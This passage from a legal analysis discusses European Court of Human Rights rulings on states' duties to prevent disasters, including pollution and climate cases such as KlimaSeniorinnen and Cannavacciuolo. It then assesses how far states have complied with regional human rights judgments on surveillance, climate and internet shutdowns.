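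## Duties to prevent large future harm: the Swiss climate case and the Italian waste case

The European Court of Human Rights has developed states' duties to prevent disasters through individual cases, without a general opinion like the Inter-American one on climate. The European Convention has no article on accidents, pollution or the climate, so the judges derived these duties from Article 2, which protects life, and Article 8, which protects private life and the home. The earliest case concerned a man who threatened one family, and by 2025 the Court had ruled on pollution in an area with 2.9 million inhabitants. A lawyer trying to make a European state prevent a disaster involving AI would have to start from these cases.

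### From a shooting to a rubbish tip

Paul Paget-Lewis, a London schoolteacher, became obsessed with a pupil named Ahmet Osman. The school told the police about this in 1987, and over the following months someone vandalised the family's home and car. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot and wounded Ahmet and killed his father, Ali. The family complained that the police should have stopped him.

In *Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998), the Court held that a state violates the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person from someone else's crimes, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. The Court rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard should count. But it also held that the duty must not place an impossible or disproportionate burden on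 the police, who have to set priorities and cannot predict everything people will do. The Osmans lost their right-to-life claim by 17 votes to 3 because the majority could not identify a stage at which the police should have known that the family's lives were in immediate danger.

The *Osman* test suits a threat to a known person better than it suits a badly run factory, where nobody can say in advance which neighbours an explosion would kill. The Court dealt with a danger of that kind in *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Poor families had built houses without permission below a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. In 1991 experts warned the authorities that methane from the rotting waste could explode. It exploded in April 1993, causing a landslide that killed 39 people, including nine close relatives of the applicant, Maşallah Öneryıldız.

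Turkey objected that he had chosen to live there illegally. The judges replied that the authorities had tolerated the settlement for years and even taxed its residents. The authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the people near the tip, and a gas-extraction system could have dealt with it at a reasonable cost. It was enough that the victims lived close to a known hazard, even if nobody knew beforehand who they would be.

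*Öneryıldız* also requires states to regulate dangerous activities before anything goes wrong. The rules must suit the activity and its level of risk, cover licensing, operation and supervision, and oblige everyone involved to take practical precautions. The state must also enforce the rules and give people the information they need to judge the danger. Evelyne Schmid and Véronique Boillet, two law professors who made a submission in the Swiss climate case, distinguished this duty to regulate from the duty to act against a specific threat. The duty to regulate is much more useful for large future harms, since a state can breach it even if nobody knew who would suffer or when.

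### Why the association could sue and the women could not

Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, whose average age is 73. The association and four individual women complained that the government was doing too little about climate change, and that worsening heatwaves endangered older women in particular. The Swiss courts had dismissed the case without examining whether the climate policy was adequate. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Grand Chamber held by 16 votes to 1 that Switzerland had violated Article 8. It also held unanimously that the Swiss courts had denied the association access to a court.

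The judges thought it would be wrong to apply the older environmental case law directly to climate change. A rubbish tip is a single source of harm with identifiable neighbours, whereas greenhouse gases come from farming, transport, heating and industry everywhere and harm whole populations through a long chain of effects. Almost anyone in Europe could therefore claim to be a victim. Accepting all those claims would have amounted to allowing an *actio popularis*, a complaint in the public interest, which the rule on victim status excludes.

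The Court set two conditions for individual applicants. Climate change must expose the applicant to harm of high intensity, and she must have a pressing need for individual protection because no adequate measures exist to reduce that harm. The judges called this threshold "especially high", and none of the four women met it. Three had described how heatwaves affected their medical conditions, but the judges thought that Switzerland's public measures or the women's own reasonable precautions could relieve the problem. The fourth had asthma but had never seen a doctor about heatwaves. Belonging to a vulnerable group was not enough. On this reasoning, a woman with the same illness might have qualified in a country that, unlike Switzerland, had no heat warnings or cooled public buildings.

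An association cannot itself be a victim of a heatwave because it cannot fall ill, but the Court let it represent the people affected on three conditions. It must operate lawfully in the country, its purpose must include defending people's human rights against climate change, and it must be genuinely qualified to speak for those under threat. Those people do not have to meet the strict conditions for individual applicants, so the association won on behalf of members who might all have failed on their own.

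The judges justified this partly by noting that climate cases are technical and expensive. They also pointed out that future generations will bear much of the burden but cannot take part in today's decisions. Nearly all Council of Europe members had joined the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental groups wide access to courts, although it does not cover climate litigation.

The European Court of Human Rights has continued to treat individuals and associations differently on standing. Its *Overview of the Case-Law 2025* (2026) describes *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, an October 2025 judgment about licences to explore for oil in the Barents Sea. Six individuals could not show that climate change had affected them intensely enough to have standing, but two NGOs did have standing. The NGOs lost on the merits because the Court found no violation in Norway's decision to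 leave the full climate assessment to a later stage.

### One country's share of the harm

Switzerland argued that a small country could do little about a global problem, which the Court called the "drop in the ocean" argument. A stricter Swiss law would not have prevented any particular heatwave. If the women had needed to prove otherwise, no climate case against a single state could succeed.

The judges divided causation into separate questions. Whether emissions change the climate, and whether this endangers people, were scientific questions, and for these the Court relied on the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which no government in the case disputed. Connecting Switzerland's failures to the danger its residents faced was harder.

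Here the Court used a rule from its earlier case law, including *O'Keeffe v. Ireland* (2014), which concerned a girl whose teacher had sexually abused her at school. An applicant has to show that reasonable measures the authorities failed to take had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, but not that proper action would have prevented it. No Swiss law could have stopped global warming, but a stricter one could have reduced the danger a little. The Court did not say how small a reduction would be too small to count.

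A state also cannot excuse itself by arguing that others pollute more. The climate treaties give each country a share of the work according to its capabilities, and the Court held each one responsible for its share. Otherwise, no state would be responsible for a harm with enough causes.

As in *Glukhin*, the Court can relax its usual standard, proof beyond reasonable doubt, where only the government has the relevant information.

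### Strict on goals, lenient on means

In earlier environmental cases the Court had left states a wide margin of appreciation. In the Swiss case it narrowed that margin on whether to fight climate change and what goals to set, because the science is clear, the damage may be irreversible, governments have a poor record, and they have already accepted the aim of carbon neutrality. States still have a wide margin in choosing how to reach those goals. Switzerland can tax fuel, subsidise heat pumps or restrict cars, or do none of these, provided that its measures can meet a serious target.

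Each state should, in principle, reach net neutrality within about three decades. To judge whether a government has stayed within its margin, the Court will look for:

- a deadline for carbon neutrality, with a carbon budget for the years until then or another way of quantifying future emissions
- intermediate targets that can meet the overall goal
- evidence that the state is keeping to its targets
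- regular updates to the targets, based on the best available evidence
- timely and consistent action, in both making the laws and carrying them out

The government must also help people adapt to the worst effects of warming, publish the information behind its policies and let the public influence them. As in *Big Brother Watch*, the Court assesses the government's measures as a whole.

Swiss law required a 20% cut in emissions between 1990 and 2020, although a government assessment in 2009 had found that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40%. Switzerland missed even this weaker target, as its average emissions from 2013 to 2020 were only about 11% below the 1990 level. Voters rejected a stricter law in a 2021 referendum. Parliament then extended the old law to 2024 and passed a new one with targets from 2031, which left no targets for 2025 to 2030.

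The government had also set no carbon budget, saying that no established method existed for calculating one. The association had calculated one by assuming that everyone in the world gets an equal share, and estimated that Switzerland would use up its remaining budget by around 2034 under its planned cuts. The judges doubted that climate rules could work without a quantified limit, though they did not decide how large the budget should be.

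They left the remedy to Switzerland, as the Court usually does. The association had asked for no damages and received €80,000 in costs.

### Judge Eicke's dissent

Tim Eicke, the British judge, cast the only vote against the finding under Article 8. He agreed that climate change was urgent and that the Swiss courts had wrongly refused to hear the case. But he objected that the majority had created a right to protection from climate change that the Convention does not contain. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly had repeatedly proposed a protocol on a healthy environment, but the governments had not adopted one. In his view, judges may not use the living instrument doctrine to add rights that states have deliberately left out.

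He also objected to the association's standing. Article 34 of the Convention lets an NGO apply only if it claims to be a victim itself. He argued that the majority had let an association act for people who were not victims either, and had so created the *actio popularis* it said it wanted to avoid. He would have waited for an application from a directly affected individual, or for a national court's request for an advisory opinion under Protocol 16.

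He was also concerned about the Court's competence, because it has nothing comparable to the team of 21 experts that reviewed Switzerland's 2022 emissions report for the United Nations. He feared that litigation would distract governments and slow them down, and he warned against seeming to hold a referendum result against Switzerland.

The Swiss government had made similar arguments, with support from most of the eight governments that intervened, and the majority answered them. It accepted that courts cannot replace parliaments, but held that democracy means more than the will of the majority and that judges must still check whether the state has obeyed the law. It added that future generations have no vote, which makes short-term decisions more likely and gives judges another reason to review them. It said it was reading the Convention in harmony with treaties that governments had freely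 joined, not enforcing the Paris Agreement. It answered the referendum argument by saying that Switzerland still had a gap in its law, whatever the voters had decided.

Eicke has the better argument on standing, because the majority's ruling is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 34. He is less convincing about the duty itself. The Court had required states to regulate known dangers since *Öneryıldız*, and it had long applied similar rules to pollution under Article 8. The judges could also see without expert help that Swiss law had no targets for 2025 to 2030. Eicke's point about competence would be much stronger if an applicant asked the Court to decide that an existing target was too weak.

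### People in other countries

The Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* reports that the Grand Chamber also rejected two other complaints on 9 April 2024, the day of the Swiss judgment. One came from Damien Carême, a former mayor of Grande-Synthe on the French coast, who had since moved away and so no longer counted as a victim.

Jurisdiction is a more important limit when harm crosses borders. It is the link that must exist between a state and a person before the state owes that person Convention rights. In *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained about the emissions of 33 states. Their complaint against Portugal failed because they had not tried the Portuguese courts, and their complaint against the other 32 failed for lack of jurisdiction.

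The applicants argued that these states controlled the emissions that endangered them. The Court held that a state owes duties to a person only if it controls the territory where she is, or the person herself. Control over her "Convention interests", such as her health, is not enough, because each European government could then owe duties to people almost anywhere in the world. The Inter-American Court, by contrast, holds a state responsible for pollution that leaves its territory and violates the rights of people elsewhere.

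The European Court of Human Rights' overview summarises two Grand Chamber judgments from July 2025 that show the limits of the rule. In the case of the South African runner Caster Semenya, the judges repeated that control over someone's interests does not create jurisdiction. As an exception, they held that Switzerland owed her a fair hearing because she had sued there, though not the other rights she claimed. In *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, they found that people hit by Russian attacks were within Russia's jurisdiction even in areas it did not control, because it had planned the attacks to gain authority over Ukraine.

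Someone harmed from abroad therefore has a much better case against a government that fires a missile than against one that fails to regulate a company. She could sue in the courts of the company's home state and insist on a fair hearing. But if those courts correctly decided that the law did not protect her, she would probably have no further claim under the Convention.

### Toxic waste in Campania

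For decades, criminal groups and others have dumped, buried and burned waste, some of it hazardous, in the countryside between Naples and Caserta. Italians call the area the *Terra dei Fuochi*, or Land of Fires. It includes 90 municipalities and is home to just over half the population of the Campania region. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights described how much the authorities had known.

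The Italian authorities had been aware of the illegal dumping since at least 1988. In 1996 a parliamentary commission described the dumps and cited a health report that cancer death rates had doubled in 35 municipalities. In 1997 an informer told another commission about the systematic burial of hazardous waste, and the state kept his statement secret until 2013. Between 2000 and 2002 the regional environment agency found about 980 illegal dumps in two provinces. Judges and prosecutors repeatedly told parliament that they could not secure convictions, because Italian law treated most environmental crimes as minor offences.

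Forty-one individuals and five associations complained to the European Court of Human Rights. Almost all the alleged direct victims had developed serious illnesses, in most cases cancer. But a doctor can rarely say that a particular tumour was caused by buried solvents rather than smoking, age or chance. If the Court had required proof of that link, Italy could have escaped responsibility largely because it had not studied the problem.

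In the Italian waste case, the Court started with the general danger. Unregulated dumping and burning of hazardous waste undoubtedly threatens life, and the applicants had long lived in places that the government itself had listed as affected. These facts established a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk that was also imminent. Article 2 therefore applied, and the Court held that it was neither necessary nor appropriate to require each applicant to prove that the pollution had caused an illness.

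"Imminent" means something different here from "immediate" in *Osman*, where the judges looked for a moment when a killing was about to happen. In Campania the risk was imminent because people had been exposed to it for years.

Italy had to assess the pollution and identify the affected areas, manage the risks it found, study the residents' health, combat the dumping and give people enough information to judge the danger they faced. It could choose its methods, but it had to act promptly and in a coordinated way. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *In the Land of Fires Italy has violated the right to life* lists slow decontamination, weak criminal penalties, insufficient health screening and a lack of information among the failings.

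The vote on Article 2 in the Italian case was unanimous, according to Verfassungsblog's *A New Step in the Greening of the Right to Life* (2025). Eicke was one of the seven judges, so his dissent in the Swiss case did not come from a general opposition to preventive duties. *Putting Out Fires* (2025), by barristers at FTB Chambers, calls the Italian judgment the first time the Court has found a violation of the right to life in a case about environmental pollution. *Öneryıldız* also involved waste, but an explosion caused the deaths there. Sommardal's *A Landmark Judgment* (2025) contrasts the Italian case with the Court's earlier rulings on waste in Campania, which concerned failures in the public collection service. In the Italian case, private parties had broken the law, and the state was responsible for not dealing with them properly.

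The judges in the Italian case refused to extend the Swiss rule on associations, which had seemed likely to open the Court to campaigners ten months earlier, in 2024. They limited the rule to climate change, which they regarded as a common concern of humankind that also burdens future generations. They rejected the complaints of all five groups, of everyone who had applied on behalf of a dead relative, and of people who could not show that they lived in a listed municipality.

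In the Italian case, the Court issued a pilot judgment, a procedure it uses when the same problem affects many people. It had left Switzerland to choose its own measures, but it told Italy to draw up a comprehensive strategy, create an independent monitoring body and set up a public information platform, all within two years of the judgment becoming final. It suspended similar complaints that it had not yet notified to the government.

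### Precaution when the science is uncertain

The European Court's version of the precautionary principle is much narrower than the everyday one, which can mean that nobody should do anything that might be dangerous. The Court's version goes back to *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), which followed a cyanide spill from a gold-processing plant. The applicants, a father and son, could not prove that cyanide had made the son's asthma worse, but the judges held that a serious risk to health was enough to require the state to assess the danger and protect people from it.

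*Cannavacciuolo* extended that approach to the right to life. A government can no longer defend itself by saying that a hazard's exact effect on a particular person is unknown, because investigating the risk is one of its main duties. In the Swiss case the Court repeated that a state should predict and evaluate harmful effects in advance, though it does not need complete data on every point before it decides.

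In both cases, however, there was little doubt that the hazard was real, since hazardous waste is poisonous and the governments in the climate cases accepted the science. The uncertainty was about who would suffer and how much. The Court has been far less receptive when the danger itself was in dispute. In *Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), people who lived near a nuclear power station wanted a court to hear their objections to its licence. They lost because they had not shown that the station exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, above all, imminent. In 1995 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, rejected a complaint about French nuclear tests in the Pacific, although the applicants had submitted a series of scientific reports.

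Someone who fears a catastrophe that experts consider merely possible is closer to those applicants than to the residents of Campania, but might still succeed with a more modest complaint. In *Hardy and Maile v. the United Kingdom* (2012), two residents of Milford Haven in Wales objected to liquefied natural gas terminals, which could cause a disaster if a ship leaked its cargo. The court accepted that Article 8 applied to this potential danger, but found no violation because Britain had regulated the terminals and assessed the risk. A state that had never assessed the risk would have had a much weaker defence.

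### What a claimant must show

Together, these cases let a claimant succeed without medical proof that the danger made her ill, and without proof that the state could have prevented the harm altogether. Once she has used the national courts, she must show that:

1. she was on the state's territory or under its control
2. the danger affected her personally, for instance because she lived in a polluted area (in climate cases, a qualified association can apply instead)
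3. it threatened her life, or was serious enough to damage her health, well-being or home life
4. the risk was real, and close in place and time, which long exposure can satisfy
5. the authorities knew about it or ought to have known
6. they failed to regulate the danger, enforce the rules or take other reasonable steps, even allowing for their margin of appreciation
7. the missing steps had a real prospect of preventing or reducing the harm

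## How far states have obeyed

A state that loses a case must carry out the judgment, but no regional court has police or bailiffs to enforce it. Other governments can embarrass a state that refuses, but they can rarely force it to comply. Most states pay the money they owe. They change their laws more slowly, and they are slowest when the change would limit their own security services.

### Who checks

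In Europe, the Committee of Ministers supervises how states carry out final judgments. The losing state sends it an action plan of the steps it intends to take, and later an action report on what it has done. Government representatives meet four times a year to discuss judgments, and NGOs can write to them about any case. Cases that need complex reforms go on an "enhanced" track, and most others go on a standard one. If a state does too little, the Committee can adopt an interim resolution, which is a formal public rebuke. As a last resort, it can ask the Court to rule on whether the state has disobeyed, as it did with Azerbaijan in 2017 and Turkey in 2022.

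The Inter-American Court supervises compliance with its own judgments. The state reports on each measure the Court ordered, and the victims and the Inter-American Commission comment on the report. The judges may hold a hearing before deciding which measures the state has completed. The Court can report a state that defies a judgment to the General Assembly of the Organization of American States, but the member governments have rarely acted on these reports.

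The African Court reports to the African Union and names the states that have not complied. The Union's Executive Council, made up of government ministers, is supposed to monitor compliance. The Union can impose sanctions but does not seem to have sanctioned any state for ignoring the Court. The ECOWAS Court in West Africa relies on each member state to designate an authority to carry out its judgments, and several have been slow to do so.

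### What the figures count

The Council of Europe's *Supervision of the Execution of Judgments and Decisions* (2026) gives the fullest figures for any of the three systems. At the end of 2025, the Committee of Ministers had 3,889 open cases against current member states. Of these, 1,162 were "leading" cases, which reveal a new problem that usually calls for a change in law or practice. The rest were repetitive cases, which came from problems the Court had already identified.

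The Committee closed 949 cases in 2025, but only 194 were leading cases, about one in seven of the leading cases open at some point that year. About 45% of the leading cases still open at the end of the year had been open for more than five years, and the share was 57% for those on the enhanced track. The number of open leading cases fell until 2019 and has risen since.

The total number of closed cases is a poor measure of reform. Suppose the police keep a Croatian woman's phone records under a badly written law, and the Court awards her €5,000. If hers is a repetitive case, the Committee can close it once Croatia has paid her and deleted the records, even if the law is unchanged. Only the leading case stays open until the law is fixed. The Committee adopted this practice in 2017, and the number of open cases fell from 8,368 to 5,895 in a year without a matching improvement in Europe's laws.

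An open case does not necessarily mean that the state has disobeyed either, since it may have finished most of a long reform. Payment is easier to measure. In 2025 the Committee registered 599 payments made on time and 232 made late. It was still waiting for confirmation of payment in 1,066 cases, more than half of them against Ukraine, where the war has made payment difficult, or Azerbaijan, which has stopped replying.

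These cases are separate from the 53,450 applications that were waiting for a decision from the Court itself at the end of 2025. The European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an average of 28 months, down from 64, for examining an "impact" case, the priority category that an early AI complaint might enter. A person harmed by a government's AI system could therefore spend years in her national courts, wait more than two years for Strasbourg, and then wait five more for the law to change, by which time the agency would probably have replaced the software.

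Viljoen counts 98 cases in which the African Court found a violation between June 2013 and 2025. His two best-known examples of full compliance come from Burkina Faso, which removed criminal penalties for defamation in print and online media after the *Konaté* judgment and did everything the Court ordered over the murder of the journalist Norbert Zongo. Both judgments concerned events under President Blaise Compaoré, whom protesters drove from power in October 2014, so his successors could obey without admitting fault of their own. Viljoen finds partial compliance in at least four other instances.

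A single compliance rate for the Americas would hide a great deal of partial compliance, because the Inter-American Court orders many different measures in one case and keeps the case open until the state has completed all of them. In *CAJAR*, for example, the case would stay open if Colombia paid the compensation, apologised and produced the documentary but did not change its intelligence law. States tend to pay and apologise first, and take longest to complete criminal investigations and pass new laws.

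Compliance rates are a poor basis for ranking the three regional systems. The European Court usually orders less and leaves the method to the state, which makes its cases easier to close. Europe's member governments jointly decide when a case is closed, whereas in the Americas the judges do. The African figures come from a small number of judgments, most of them against Tanzania.

### What states did after the surveillance rulings

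The quickest complete reform followed the Swedish interception case, *Centrum för rättvisa*. In 2024 Sweden adopted rules that filled all the gaps the Court had found. The Committee closed the case in 2025, four years after the judgment, leaving Sweden with no open cases.

Britain had replaced the law at issue in *Big Brother Watch* before it lost the case. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a senior judge must approve a minister's warrant for bulk interception, which answers the Court's main objection. The government later proposed stronger protection for journalists' material. The Council of Europe does not list the case among Britain's main outstanding ones at the end of 2025.

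Britain has been slower with police databases. One group of open cases concerns DNA profiles, fingerprints and photographs that police kept after arrests or minor convictions without real review. This description fits *S. and Marper*, which Britain lost in 2008, and *Gaughran*, a 2020 case about photographs that police could search with facial recognition. In a similar case, *Catt v. the United Kingdom*, the police deleted every entry on a lifelong peace activist, and the Committee closed the case in 2025 after new data protection rules, guidance and training.

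Hungary is the clearest example of long delay. In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), two members of a watchdog group complained that the justice minister could let counter-terrorism police search homes and record communications without a judge's approval. The Court held that Hungarian law had too few safeguards against abuse. In 2023 the Committee of Ministers urged Hungary in an interim resolution to change the law without further delay, according to the Council of Europe's *The Committee of Ministers urges Hungary to align law on secret surveillance* (2023).

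Three years later the case was still open. The Council of Europe's *Cases examined at 1563rd meeting (HR) from 9-11 June 2026* (2026) lists it with a newer judgment, *Klaudia Csikos*, about the alleged use of secret surveillance to identify a journalist's sources. In February 2026 Hungary lost again in the European Court of Human Rights' *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), which concerned secret intelligence gathering to test the integrity of state employees.

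Yet Hungary has obeyed some privacy rulings. In *L.B. v. Hungary* (2023), the Court objected to the tax authority publishing a man's name and home address on a list of tax debtors. By January 2024 a new law had removed home addresses from the lists and limited them to businesses owing more than 100 million forints. The government gave up very little by making this change, whereas complying with *Szabó and Vissy* would mean giving up some control over its security services.

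Bulgaria lost a case about secret surveillance in 2007 and another, *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria*, in January 2022. The second also covered the storage of everyone's communications data. According to the Council of Europe's *Table of cases under enhanced supervision of the Committee of Ministers* (2026), the Committee last examined the 2022 case in September 2023, and Bulgaria sent new information in January 2026. The newsletter *Data Protection Insider* (2026) then reported another European ruling that the country's surveillance framework lacked safeguards.

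The gap between examinations is not unusual, because the Committee has far more open cases than it can discuss in a year. In 2025 it discussed 151 cases or groups of cases. In June 2026 it examined nine Polish judgments, all on the courts or the treatment of judges, and none on surveillance. *Pietrzak* was only two years old by then, and Poland does not appear to have passed the reform it requires. The laws at issue date from a previous government, which might have made them easier to change, but the new government now has the powers they grant as well as the duty to carry out the judgment.

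Armenia shows that full reform is possible, even if it takes a long time. In *Sefilyan v. Armenia* (2012), the Court found that the rules on phone tapping were too vague. A new code of criminal procedure, in force since 2022, specifies the offences for which police may tap phones, whose phones they may tap, for how long, and how they must handle the recordings. The Committee closed the case in 2025.

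### Russia's open cases

Russia is not expected to carry out *Glukhin*, *Podchasov* or the older *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). In *Zakharov*, the Court found that a system giving the security services direct access to mobile phone calls had too few safeguards against abuse. Under Russian laws adopted in June 2022, the authorities must not carry out judgments that became final after 15 March 2022, including *Glukhin* and *Podchasov*. International law still requires Russia to obey rulings on what it did before leaving the Convention on 16 September 2022.

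In 2025 the Committee examined *Roman Zakharov* with seven other groups of cases, 82 judgments in all. It urged Russia to repeal or amend the laws on police operations, the security service and communications. It also raised the storage of all internet communications and the duty to decrypt them, the subjects of *Podchasov*. Russia no longer replies to the Committee's decisions or attends its meetings.

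At the end of 2025 the Committee had 3,025 open cases against Russia, almost 44% of its caseload. Unpaid awards and interest came to more than three billion euros, including sums Russia owes in disputes with other states. The Committee has asked its staff to bring the judgments to the attention of the United Nations, of which Russia is still a member, and Russian NGOs continue to send it evidence. This keeps a record that a later government could act on, but it does not protect people whom cameras in Moscow identify now.

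### Colombia and West Africa

Colombia had until March 2026 to bring its intelligence law into line with *CAJAR* and does not appear to have met that deadline. Until the law changes, officials must apply the judgment directly. A person could therefore already rely on it against an agency that used her records to train a model, but only if the official who receives her request knows the judgment and is willing to follow it.

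Compliance with the West African rulings is hard to measure, because a state can obey much of an order against future shutdowns simply by not imposing another. Nigeria had lifted its Twitter ban six months before it lost its case, so its remaining duty was to bring its laws and policies into line with free expression. In Senegal, Ousmane Sonko, the politician whose conviction set off the 2023 protests, had become prime minister by the time the ECOWAS Court ruled against the state in 2025. Togo's record looks worse. Internet monitors reported that it restricted social media again during protests in June 2025, five years after the court had ordered it to prevent further shutdowns.

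### What Switzerland and Italy did

In June 2024 both chambers of the Swiss parliament declared that Switzerland was already doing enough to satisfy *KlimaSeniorinnen*. The Committee of Ministers strongly welcomed the Swiss Climate Act and a revised law on carbon dioxide, which took effect in January 2025 and set a timetable for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, but the case was still open at the end of 2025.

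Switzerland now has much of what the Court asked for, but the judgment deserves only part of the credit. Voters had approved the Climate Act in June 2023, and parliament passed the revised carbon law a few weeks before the Court ruled, so these laws are not evidence that Switzerland acted because of the Court. A government might similarly satisfy a ruling on AI with a law it was going to pass anyway.

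The link is clearer in Italy. In August 2025, about six months after *Cannavacciuolo*, the government issued urgent measures that created new waste offences, increased penalties and distinguished between more and less dangerous waste. The measures addressed prosecutors' old complaint about weak penalties. But the Court's specific orders went well beyond criminal law, and Italy has until 2027 to carry them out.

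Italy's record in another pollution case is a reason for caution. In *Cordella and Others v. Italy* (2019), the Court found that the authorities had failed to protect people living near a steelworks. The Committee was still examining the case in June 2026, seven years after the judgment became final. Cleaning up a site requires money and many years of cooperation between several authorities, so it is harder than raising a criminal penalty, which takes one decree.

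| Ruling | What the state had to do | What the state did | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) | Reform secret phone tapping | No reform | Open; Russia does not reply |
| *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016) | Add safeguards to security surveillance | No adequate reform | Open; back before the Committee in June |
| Togo internet shutdown (2020) | Pay compensation, prevent shutdowns, pass protective laws | Reportedly restricted social media again in 2025 | Not carried out in full |
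| *Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom* (2021) | Add independent authorisation and protect journalists' material | Had already passed a new Act | Main defect addressed |
| *Ekimdzhiev v. Bulgaria* (2022) | Add safeguards to surveillance and data retention | Sent information in January 2026 | Open |
| Nigeria Twitter ban (2022) | Not repeat the ban; align its laws with free expression | Had already lifted the ban | Legal reform unclear |
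| *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023) | Pay €16,200; stop similar violations | No sign of action | Open; Russia does not reply |
| *CAJAR v. Colombia* (2023) | Amend the intelligence law, open the files, investigate | No sign of an amended law | Deadline passed in March |
| *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024) | End blanket storage and decryption duties | No sign of action | Open; Russia does not reply |
| *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024) | Fill the gaps in its climate law | New climate laws in force since January 2025 | Largely addressed; open at the last count |
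| *Pietrzak v. Poland* (2024) | Reform surveillance, data retention and anti-terrorism rules | No sign of a reform | Not carried out |
| *Cannavacciuolo v. Italy* (2025) | Adopt a strategy, a monitoring body and an information platform | Stronger criminal law | Deadline in 2027 |
| Senegal internet restrictions (2025) | Respect free expression online | No sign of legal reform | Unclear |

### Governments that stay and refuse

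A state can stop cooperating with a human rights system without leaving it. Azerbaijan, which accounts for a tenth of all open cases against member states, last wrote to the Committee about the judgments against it in March 2025. In one of those cases, a 2007 judgment about the authorities' failure to enforce court orders, it last sent information in September 2008.

Turkey takes part in the meetings but has refused to release Osman Kavala, a philanthropist in prison since 2017. The Court found that the authorities had detained him to silence him, and in 2022 it ruled that Turkey had failed to obey that judgment. The Committee discussed his case at every meeting in 2025 without concrete progress. The other 45 governments' failure to get him released suggests that they would find it very hard to make a determined government switch off a secret AI system.

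### Withdrawals in Africa and the Americas

Most withdrawals from the African Court's individual complaints procedure followed particular cases. Rwanda withdrew shortly before a hearing in the case of Victoire Ingabire, an imprisoned opposition leader. Tanzania had lost more cases than any other state when it withdrew. Benin withdrew in March 2020, a year after losing a case brought by the opposition politician Sébastien Ajavon. Côte d'Ivoire followed in late April, days after the Court ordered it to suspend an arrest warrant against Guillaume Soro, a former prime minister. Tunisia withdrew after the Court ordered it in 2022 to repeal decrees by which President Kais Saied had taken exceptional powers.

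These withdrawals have sharply cut the number of new cases. Viljoen doubts this will change soon, because the Court had never found a violation by four of the states that still accept complaints, and others were under military rule when he wrote. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger also left ECOWAS in January 2025, so their residents can no longer challenge future internet shutdowns in its court, although they can still go to the African Court.

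In the Americas only two states have left the Convention: Trinidad and Tobago, in a dispute over the death penalty, and Venezuela, which renounced it in 2012. Others have tried to leave the Court while remaining in the Convention. In 1999 Alberto Fujimori, then president of Peru, announced that his country no longer accepted the Court's jurisdiction. The judges replied that a state could do this only by renouncing the whole Convention, and Peru resumed cooperation after he lost power. His daughter Keiko is now president, and her government talks of reforming the system rather than leaving it.

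The Dominican Republic's constitutional court ruled in 2014 that the country had never validly accepted the Court's jurisdiction. Nicaragua left the Organization of American States in 2023 and ignores the Court's orders, though it has not renounced the Convention. The Court still counts both among the twenty states it can judge, so its reach in practice is somewhat narrower than that number suggests.

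### The European dispute over migration

The most serious recent challenge to the European Court came from governments that intend to stay in the Convention. In May 2025 nine leaders, led by those of Italy and Denmark, published a letter arguing that the Court had stretched the Convention too far and made it too hard to expel foreign criminals. In December, 27 governments signed a statement calling for narrower readings of the ban on inhuman treatment and the right to family life. The Chişinău Declaration followed in May 2026. Britain's Conservative Party went further in October 2025, promising to withdraw the country from the Convention.

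The dispute concerns a fairly small part of the Court's work. Cases about the reception, expulsion and extradition of foreigners make up 7% of the leading cases on the enhanced track, but some of them are very large. In *H.Q. and Others v. Hungary*, which became final in 2025, the Court noted that Hungary had removed people more than 150,000 times in 2022 without a proper asylum procedure, and that a new decree kept the same system in place.

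The governments did not ask for weaker rules on surveillance or personal data. But judges who give states more room on migration may find it hard to be strict elsewhere, and the Chişinău Declaration repeated that national security widens the margin of appreciation. An interior ministry that uses AI to decide which asylum claims need a closer look would benefit from the extra room on both migration and national security. Mattias Guyomar, the Court's President, wrote in its annual report that "anti-judicial populism" was rising, and he treated public confidence in the courts as a priority.

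### Influence beyond the losing state

Viljoen argues that the African Court should not be judged mainly by whether losing states obey its orders. Judges, legislators and officials in other countries can also use its reasoning to prevent the same violation at home, before anyone has to sue. He wants national law to require judges to consider the Court's case law, and the African Union to develop model laws from it.

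His best evidence is *Konaté*, the judgment against imprisonment for defamation. Courts in Kenya, Lesotho and Malawi all mentioned it when they later struck down their own countries' criminal defamation laws. In Malawi, prosecutors had charged Chisa Mbele over a Facebook post alleging that a former defence chief had taken money from a businessman. Mbele's lawyers framed their challenge around *Konaté*, and the judge who allowed the challenge to proceed relied heavily on the judgment.

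The other two examples are weaker. The Kenyan court mentioned *Konaté* twice without analysing it, and the court in Lesotho gave it two sentences. Both courts paid more attention to a resolution of the African Commission, which is soft law but sets out more clearly what states should do. They might well have reached the same result without *Konaté*.

In 2020 South Africa's Constitutional Court relied partly on the African Court's judgment in *Mtikila*, a Tanzanian case about candidates who belong to no political party, in deciding that freedom of association includes the freedom not to associate. It struck down a rule that only party members could stand for parliament. A Malawian judge cited the African Court's opinion on vagrancy laws at length but left the offence in place, urging the government and parliament to review it.

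Benin is the strongest counterexample. Although the African Charter is part of its national law, its judges have often ignored the Court, even when lawyers cited the relevant judgments. Formal status evidently matters less than whether judges know the case law and want to use it. All of Viljoen's positive examples come from common law countries, where judges routinely look to earlier decisions.

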